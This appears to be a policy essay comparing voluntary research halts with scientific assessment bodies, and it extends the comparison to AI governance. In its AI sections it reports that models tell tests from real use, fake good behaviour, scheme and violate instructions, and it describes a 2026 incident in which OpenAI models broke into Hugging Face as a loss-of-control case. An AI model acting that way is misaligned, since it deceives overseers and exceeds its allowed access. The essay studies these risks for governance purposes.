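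In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that set physical containment levels from P1 to P4 and biological containment levels from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers could trade one kind of containment for the other. For many experiments with primate DNA, they could use either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the safer EK3 bacteria.

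Berg and colleagues had expected the containment required for each level of risk to change, and the NIH relaxed the rules considerably from 1979, after years without a known accident. The NIH could enforce the rules because a laboratory that broke them might lose its grants. Private companies didn't have to follow them. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the conference's own write-up, says the techniques had no practical application yet, so few people had money at stake. That soon changed. In 1977 a University of California team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier the NIH hadn't yet certified, and the public heard about it only months later.

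Critics complained that the organisers had limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Critics also objected that scientists were regulating themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy said that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents looked into them.

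The second complaint is fair, because the people who wrote the rules wanted to resume their experiments, but there is little sign that the rules were lax. The Cambridge board, which had no stake in the research, recommended letting it continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in less than four days. It also left the question of altering people to another generation, who had much more trouble with it.

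### Bird flu, 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use in place of people. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details.

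On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They said they wanted to explain the benefits of the work and give governments time to consider it. The pause was easy to arrange because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, the two leading teams took part, and both had NIH funding that the US government could have withdrawn.

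The pause held for about a year. During that time the advisory board changed its mind and both papers came out in full. In January 2013 the researchers said the pause had served its purpose and work should resume in countries that had settled their rules. American-funded laboratories had to wait a little longer for their rules.

The flu researchers kept their promise to pause, but this only delayed further experiments. Both teams had already done the ones that caused the alarm. The argument continued, and the US government stopped funding similar research on flu and two other viruses from 2014 to 2017. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in any of seven ways, including making them spread more easily, where it could do serious harm to society. The American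 Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, says the policy will make it harder to deal with future outbreaks.

### Heritable gene editing, 2015 to 2019

Editing the DNA of a human embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on. By 2015 a cheap new tool called CRISPR had made this practical. That December the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society helped to organise a summit in Washington. In their statement, the organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus", but they allowed laboratory research on embryos.

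The statement didn't specify who would decide that society had reached a consensus, and it assigned nobody to monitor the clinics. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. A researcher who wanted to go ahead could then argue about whether those conditions applied to him.

The restraint agreed in Washington lasted about three years before He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored it. He and a small team edited embryos to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and twin girls were born in 2018. The work became public that November, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, but none had raised the alarm publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

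In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two CRISPR pioneers, and Paul Berg, whose own letter had appeared 45 years earlier. They wanted governments to promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and found broad support at home.

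Governments never adopted that plan as a group. Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, didn't sign, and the national academies and the World Health Organization set up expert bodies instead. Still, the norm survived after He Jiankui broke it. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and the organisers of a third summit, in 2023, said heritable editing remained unacceptable for now. It is hard to know whether anyone has quietly done it since.

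### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life mostly uses only one. Natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

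On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating such an organism. They also published a supporting 299-page technical report and asked other scientists to find mistakes in it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who joined the warning, used to work on creating such an organism herself. Zadeh notes in *The Doomsday Organism* that public funders in the United States, China and Europe had supported work in this direction.

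This halt is unusual because it came before anyone could make mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says this may be possible in ten to 30 years, but George Church of Harvard told *Harvard Magazine* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published results. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus reported in *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* that no research group seemed to be trying to make it.

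Scientists have built the agreement gradually. In February 2025, a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar produced an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would pose no severe risks (*Danger in the mirror*, The Biologist). By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary promises from scientists and funders, as a step towards stronger government action.

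The latest decisions come mostly from funders. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The policy doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money, and the US Government says in a footnote that stopping all such work nationwide would require a new law. Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

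The remaining disagreement is mostly about where research should stop. In a brief published by United Nations University, the UN's scientific advisers call the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. Mirror molecules may also make good drugs, because the body is slow to break them down. The harder case is the mirror ribosome, a copy of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It would make useful molecules much easier to produce, but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the technical report and runs a company that works with mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line shouldn't be "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then put the world at risk.

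Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules and thinks a broad moratorium on early research is premature. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* he says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that the research could benefit medicine. David Perrin, a biochemist in Canada, doubts the danger. He told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria.

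The halt has held for two years, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody can break it yet. The evidence will be stronger if the halt still holds when a mirror cell is a few years' work away and a company thinks it could sell something made with one.

### The call to pause AI training, March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

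More than 1,000 people signed the letter within about a week, and more than 30,000 eventually did, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. A few early signatures turned out to be fake, which drew press coverage.

Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of existing AI said it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from exploited workers and biased systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Yann LeCun rejected the whole idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

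No laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk launched his own AI company.

The letter had several weaknesses that the biologists' halts of 1974 and 2012 had avoided. Fouchier and Kawaoka could promise to stop because they ran the experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the AI letter, so its signers were mostly asking other people to stop. By contrast, the companies' 2026 proposals for slowing down came from the people who would have to do it. The letter's demand that all key actors take part was sensible, but it meant that any company could wait for the others, and nobody had the job of bringing them together.

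The limit was also hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and developers can't be sure how capable a system will be until they have trained it. A company could have kept going and said, perhaps sincerely, that it didn't expect to pass GPT-4, and outsiders couldn't have checked. The letter also offered companies nothing in return for pausing, though they risked losing customers, staff and investors to rivals. Szilard, by contrast, had considered that physicists who kept quiet would lose credit, and he later suggested extra pay for young ones.

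The letter did not bring about a moratorium, but it got politicians and newspapers talking about dangerous AI that spring, which may have been all that some signers expected.

### Comparing the six

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Control of funding | Commercial value at the time | Would a breach show? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | A handful | Scattered, but a few journals controlled publication | Hopes of nuclear power, no product | Yes, in print | Collapsed after about three weeks in 1939; held in the US from 1940 until official secrecy took over |
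| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Perhaps dozens, and growing | Strong in the US, through the NIH | None yet | Often, when researchers published | Held about seven months, then gave way to graded rules |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | A few | Strong, since both main teams had NIH money | Little | Probably, when researchers published | Held about a year |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015–19 | Many | Weak | Possible fertility treatments | Only if someone talked | Broken in 2018; no formal moratorium followed |
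| Mirror life, 2024–26 | None yet | Fairly strong for public money, weak for private | None for organisms; some for mirror molecules | Uncertain | Holding, but untested |
| AI training, 2023 | A few companies | The companies and their investors | Very high | Not reliably | No laboratory paused |

Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. But they could detect an organism only after somebody had made it, which may be too late.

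Halts seem to hold when few groups can do the work, when a funder or journal can refuse researchers who ignore them, and when nobody is about to make much money. AI in 2023 met only the first condition. An organiser who wants a better result needs a source of leverage like NIH grants in 1974 or journal editors in 1940. The supply of computing power is the obvious candidate, because every frontier project needs a great deal of it.

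The two fission attempts make the best comparison because they involved many of the same people, the same journal and the same secret. The number of groups and the commercial value hardly changed between April 1939 and June 1940. But by 1940 Germany was conquering France, and Breit needed only American editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed the agreement of physicists in Paris. Neither difference fits neatly into the table, yet a shared enemy may matter more than any factor listed there. If so, an agreement that has to include both the United States and China would be harder to reach.

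Six cases can't prove any of this. Even if each of the first four features could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The features also tend to occur together. For example, work with no commercial value attracts little private money and so depends on public funders, which makes it impossible to tell from these cases whether the lack of commercial value or the dependence on public funders matters more.

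These six cases are also a skewed sample, because they are famous and people remember dramatic halts. Laboratories that quietly dropped a dangerous experiment left no record, and neither did most proposals that colleagues dismissed in conversation. Scientists may also propose a halt mainly when they expect to give up little. Low commercial value would then explain both why they proposed it and why others agreed. The cases aren't independent either, since the mirror-life scientists modelled their meeting on Asilomar.

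Even the outcomes are open to argument. If the flu pause counts as a failure because it came after the crucial experiments, and mirror life is left out as untested, the only successes are recombinant DNA and the American half of the fission case. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months before rules replaced it, and the Second World War made restraint easier in the American fission case.

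## Running a standing scientific assessment

Most voluntary halts scientists have tried lasted months or a few years. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted almost four decades, and countries have cut their use of those chemicals by nearly 99 percent. Its negotiators required governments to reconsider the limits every few years in light of the science, rather than trying to settle everything at the start. The experts who reviewed the science for those governments formed an early assessment body, a standing group that examines the evidence and reports to governments. AI now has two such bodies, and both borrow from the ozone and climate assessments.

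### One ozone report in place of many

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. American, British and other European bodies spent the next ten years reviewing the evidence separately and reaching different conclusions, so a government could pick whichever review suited its chemical industry. Even the US National Academy of Sciences' own estimates of the eventual ozone loss varied, from about 7 percent in 1976 to more than 16 percent in 1979 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

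Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, organised a single international review instead. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed to it, and it was published in three volumes in 1986. The sponsors included three American agencies, two UN bodies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. Specialists already knew most of what was in the review, but negotiators who disliked the findings no longer had a rival report to cite, and their own country's scientists had often helped to write this one. Edward Parson, who wrote the treaty history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), thinks the review did a lot to advance the negotiations.

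The negotiators still acted before the science was complete. In September 1987 they agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s, although nobody had yet proved what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. The limits then tightened quickly:

- In March 1988 a group of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern mid-latitudes and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont, the largest producer, announced within two weeks that it would stop making them.
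- In 1990, after the first full set of panel reports, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.
- In 1992, after an update, they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996 and added more chemicals.
- In 2016 they agreed to cut HFCs, which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but heat the climate.

One of the panels looked at technology, and many of its members worked for companies that used CFCs. It reported in 1989 that industry could stop using nearly all CFCs by 2000. This finding may have mattered as much as the atmospheric science, because a chemical is much easier to ban when it has a replacement. AI has no comparable group. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has listed measures for governing AI but says the evidence on whether they work is still thin.

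Ozone was also an easier problem than AI. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacements.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, has 195 member governments and has finished six rounds of reports. It does no research of its own. Each big report goes through the same steps:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline, and the governments approve it.
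2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected group of scientists chooses among them. For the sixth round they had 2,858 nominations and picked 721 people, looking for a balance of expertise, region and gender.
3. The authors write a first draft, and any qualified expert can comment on it.
4. They write a second draft, and both experts and governments comment. The authors have to answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they have done so.
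5. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. Nothing goes in until the delegates agree, but the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the science in the full report.
6. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without arguing over each line.

The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change took nearly four years from approved outline to publication, including a two-week approval session. Its 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 per author.

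IPCC authors express uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "likely" at least 66, and "unlikely" at most 33. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2001 the authors called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95 percent) in 2013, so anyone could see that the case had become stronger. Ordinary readers tend to take "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent, so it helps to print the number beside the word.

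AI assessments would benefit from the same discipline. The UN panel warned in July 2026 that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One official could read "may" as a 1 percent chance and another as an even chance.

### What line-by-line approval buys, and what it costs

Governments find it hard to dispute a summary that their own delegates have approved. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that negotiators in later UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen an approved summary, which gives it a "perceived binding force". This is probably the main reason to accept such a slow procedure. Saudi Arabia and the United States can still disagree about what to do, but they start from a text that both have accepted.

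Delegates also use the approval session to protect their countries' interests. In 2014 they removed one summary's charts of emissions by country income group, because the charts were relevant to who should pay for cutting emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

The IPCC has often been too cautious. In 2001 it projected that sea level would rise by about 2 millimetres a year, but satellites then measured a little over 3. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most of the models used for its 2007 report predicted. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed cases like these in 2013 and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

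Projections of global temperature have been about right, and the errors haven't all been in the same direction. A 2007 IPCC report included a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was far too alarming. The embarrassment helped prompt an outside review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010.

In the sea-level case, the caution seems to have come from the scientists rather than from governments. In 2007 they left part of the possible speed-up of ice sheets out of their main projection because they couldn't yet put reliable numbers on it. They said so in the text, but many readers only noticed the projected range. Bommasani says that people who need to agree will concentrate on expected outcomes they can support with numbers, and so may leave out the extremes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about these extreme risks. An AI body could therefore understate the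 danger of loss of control even if governments had no say in its text. One remedy would be to require a separate chapter on the worst plausible outcomes, whether or not its authors can agree on how likely those outcomes are.

### Two assessments of AI

Governments at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first full report had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN. Panel members commented on drafts, but their governments had no power to approve or block the text.

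The UN panel grew out of the work of an advisory group to the secretary-general. According to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington, the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the global debate on AI and concluded that the debate lacked a shared scientific basis. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026, for three years.

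The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. Members serve as individuals, not for their governments, so the panel still includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, as well as two members from China. But the American objection may well keep the panel's findings out of American policy, which matters because most frontier AI companies are American.

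| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | 234 for the 2021 report on physical science | 96 in 2025, over 100 in 2026 | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Approve the outline, nominate authors, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members; no approval of the text |
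| Disagreement | Calibrated terms; competing interpretations in the text | Competing views in the text | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point |
| Speed | About four years for the 2021 report | About a year, with shorter updates in between | Three months for the preliminary report; annual reports and briefs |

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its members met for three days in person and more than 60 times online. They covered far more than safety, including farming, schools, deepfakes and the thousands of languages that AI handles badly. The UN says the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

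The panel's reports also deal with subjects such as crop forecasts and translation errors in hospitals. This breadth gives a minister from a country without its own AI industry more reason to read them, but leaves much less room to cover loss of control. The panel also can't cover military subjects, so it can't assess what happens if armed forces hand decisions to AI agents, which is one of the more obvious ways for people to lose control of AI.

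The two bodies reached broadly similar conclusions about control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant abilities. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. Five months later, the UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating instructions is accumulating. It warned that current oversight doesn't cover systems that fake good behaviour, scheme or notice that they are in a test.

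After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, a short report on a single subject, on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

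The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are not independent of each other, so their agreement is less convincing than it would otherwise be. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also contributed to the 2025 edition of the report. The panel cites the 2026 edition for some of its most important points, including the claim that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government should give the two reports somewhat more weight than a single source, but much less than two independent ones.

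### Evidence that ages within months

Work on the first full *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on hard tests of reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it before the report came out in January. His team published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

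The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would increase by a factor of 3 to 8 during a yearly reporting cycle. Over the 47 months that the IPCC needed for its 2021 report, it would increase by a factor of at least 100 and perhaps more than 3,000. An IPCC-style report on AI capabilities would be badly out of date by the time governments approved it.

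The panel's own report, produced in three months, went out of date almost as badly. In July the panel wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By September OpenAI had announced its automated research intern, which already worked on tasks of that length. The report also omits the Hugging Face break-in, the most important safety incident of the year so far, because the break-in happened in the month the report was released.

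One sensible way to deal with old evidence is to say which way it is likely to be wrong. The panel did this with results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers when both had up to two hours. AI had improved since those tests, so the panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This works for abilities, which rarely decline, but not for safeguards, because a measure that stopped last year's models may fail against this year's.

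Speed also leaves less time for checking. The IPCC collects tens of thousands of comments before it publishes, but the UN panel published first and described its report as a foundation for consulting outside experts later. A reviewer would probably have caught one small inconsistency. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but later in the report the figure is roughly 60 percent of employment in the United States, and the starting year is 1940. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version", in time for world leaders' annual gathering in New York.

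The *International AI Safety Report* also saves time on sources. Bommasani, one of its writers, notes that they don't have to be peer-reviewed. The writers judge each source by its originality, its impact, and how open it is about methods, limitations and opposing views. Using unreviewed sources is hard to avoid in AI, since much of the best evidence first appears on a company's website. Medicine has a formal system, called GRADE, for scoring the strength of a body of evidence. A simple version for AI would let readers see which claims rest on replicated studies and which on a company's announcement.

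An organiser can use the IPCC's careful process for some questions and the panel's faster one for others. Questions that change slowly, such as how to tell whether a test of dangerous abilities measures what it should, could go through several rounds of review. Capabilities and incidents need short briefs within weeks, with a date on every figure and a plain warning that reviewers haven't finished checking them.

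### Data that companies choose to share

Ozone scientists, too, relied on companies to report how much CFC they produced, and outsiders couldn't inspect every factory. But researchers could measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

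Outside scientists rely heavily on developers for evidence of a frontier model's hidden abilities. The UN panel says that AI developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. Developers also set the level of risk at which they will hold a model back, and no outsider verifies it. Even promising research tools depend on developers' cooperation. For instance, researchers can train a program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but most lack the access they need to do this with closed models.

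The panel's own report illustrates the problem. Its account of how AI found old flaws in widely used software draws heavily on publications by Anthropic, which made the model, and Mozilla, which used it. The account may well be right, since Mozilla's engineers had to fix the flaws and would have noticed if they didn't exist. But companies decide which results to publish and when, so an assessment body that can only review published work depends on those decisions.

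Experts haven't agreed on how to turn test results into estimates of risk, so more data alone wouldn't be enough. Drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU, in its code of practice, asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what it is. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, give each step a probability and combine them. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, where nobody can draw up a complete list.

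To illustrate Bengio's three conditions with invented numbers, suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a harmful goal, a 50 percent chance of being able to pursue it if it does, and a 40 percent chance of finding surroundings that allow it. Multiplying these gives a 2 percent chance of losing control. But if each number could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 0.25 to 16 percent. The IPCC would call the low end "exceptionally unlikely" and the high end "unlikely", and a government would respond very differently to each.

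Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, tiered disclosure that lets fewer people see the most sensitive details, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. The UN panel could be one of those institutions if it had a right to see confidential test results, but it now depends on what others publish or volunteer. Companies would object that any of the panel's 40 members, who come from all over the world, could leak the results. To address that objection, a small technical group with security clearance could review the results and report its conclusions to the full panel without the details.

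### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. Both bodies are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but Bengio has publicly backed specific policies by signing the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

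The IPCC has had the same trouble. Robert Watson, who had organised the ozone review, became its chair in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In 2002 the US government backed another candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, and Watson lost his post. Pachauri then drew criticism for endorsing a specific limit on carbon dioxide, although he said he was speaking personally. The outside reviewers warned in 2010 that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility.

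There is little sign that Bengio has skewed the reports towards his own views. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes how much experts disagree on loss of control, which would be odd if the aim were to alarm people. The chairs make stronger claims when they speak for themselves. In the press release for the preliminary report, Ressa called the risks to "our species" too high, according to the UN. A reader could easily mistake her statement for a finding of all 40 members.

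Critics have also objected to the content. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the September brief treats the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure of the model rather than as the company's failure to supervise it. They think this draws attention away from legal liability and towards technical fixes. They also call the panel opaque. Dignum served on the advisory group that proposed the panel, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their criticism as hostility to the UN.

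The complaint about framing is only partly fair. When the panel announced the brief, it said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it recommended looking at incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But it called the possibility of AI agents adopting goals of their own the "more insidious and grave concern", and newspapers were bound to lead with that. The security researchers who signed the October letter on containing AI avoided this dispute by taking no position on the cause. The panel could have given the two explanations equal space. A government that prefers a less alarming assessment of loss of control can cite *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*, the October review, much as governments could choose among ozone reviews before 1986.

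Conflicts of interest are a further worry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's July report names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding, but the IPCC requires its authors to declare theirs at the start.

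The best argument for keeping Bengio is that a new body needs a well-known leader, and hardly anyone else has his standing with scientists in both the West and China. That is a decent reason for him to chair one assessment, but it only weakly supports his chairing both. If he made a serious mistake, or a government tried to discredit him, both assessments would suffer at once. He could hand one to a scientist who has signed none of the appeals, ideally one whom sceptics trust. Otherwise, he could stop signing public appeals while he leads either body.

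### Should NeurIPS organise the consensus?

Bommasani thinks AI has plenty of research and at least one good summary of it, but still lacks a process for scientists who disagree to work towards agreement. He wants the NeurIPS conference to provide one.

He proposes three fairly cheap trials. A standing working group would hold discussions through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey what scientists think. The third trial would add debates to the main programme, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far people agree.

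He would start with narrow technical questions. One is which tests of AI systems are good enough for a law to rely on, since the EU's AI Act requires "state of the art" evaluation and somebody has to define that. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover. Some researchers defend limits based on the computing power used in training, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures. Lawmakers need an answer, which depends more on evidence than on politics.

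The argument for NeurIPS is mainly its reach. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, from many countries and branches of AI, and the conference already runs a large online reviewing system that could collect opinions from people who can't travel. It is also one of the most cited venues in science. A panel of 40 can't match that reach, and AI researchers may take a conclusion more seriously if it comes from their own conference. Bommasani argues that the AI summits are too political for the job. In 2023 the American vice president came to talk about the full range of AI risks, but in 2025 her successor said he hadn't come to talk about safety.

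Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, but Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and that its scope has always grown. To the objection that the field is too divided, he replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that opponents can often agree on better measurements or on how to settle a question. For example, experts who disagree about how dangerous it is to release a model's inner workings have largely agreed to ask how much risk a release adds to what already exists.

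Those are reasonable answers, but the objection about industry is harder to meet. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, employ many of its attendees, and are well represented among its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules stop people from judging a colleague's paper, but they would help little if half the people voting on which safety tests are valid worked for companies that have to pass them.

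The case has weakened further since he wrote. He completed the proposal before the UN panel existed, and noted in a footnote that the panel might not survive American opposition. It has survived, with members from every region. The sanctions dispute of March 2026 showed that a conference under US jurisdiction can't guarantee that Chinese scientists will always be able to take part, and a consensus without them would be of limited use to Beijing. NeurIPS also wouldn't make the leadership of AI assessment much more varied, since Bengio sits on its advisory board.

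The debates and surveys are still worth trying because they cost little and nobody has to accept the result. NeurIPS could ask several thousand researchers which tests of dangerous abilities they trust, publish the answers from company and university researchers separately, and give them to the UN panel in time for its 2027 report. Bommasani himself warns that competing efforts to build consensus can split a field, which is a good reason for the conference to supply evidence and leave the official assessment to the panel.

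## Doing joint technical work

Scientists from rival countries can produce new evidence together by building instruments, running trials and sharing data, whereas an assessment body can only review existing evidence. They can often do this even when political agreement is impossible, because a government can help to measure something without promising to limit it. From 1958 to 1996, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War worked intermittently on ways to detect secret nuclear tests, mostly while their governments continued testing.

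### The Geneva experts and the hidden tests

A country could cheat on a nuclear test ban by exploding a bomb underground and calling the tremor an earthquake. In early 1958, as the Soviet Union called for a halt to tests, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to have experts study how to monitor a ban, according to the National Security Archive. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that a single Western team from four countries faced four Eastern delegations.

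They agreed that radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air. Scoville writes that a ground post could detect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion within 5 to 20 days, and an aircraft could do so in 2 to 5 days if its crew knew roughly where to look.

Underground tests were much harder to detect. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station should be a push, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But background noise can hide the first movement of a small event. The experts also had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in 1957. They used it to design a network of about 180 stations, which they thought could identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton test. That would leave 20 to 100 doubtful tremors a year for inspectors to investigate.

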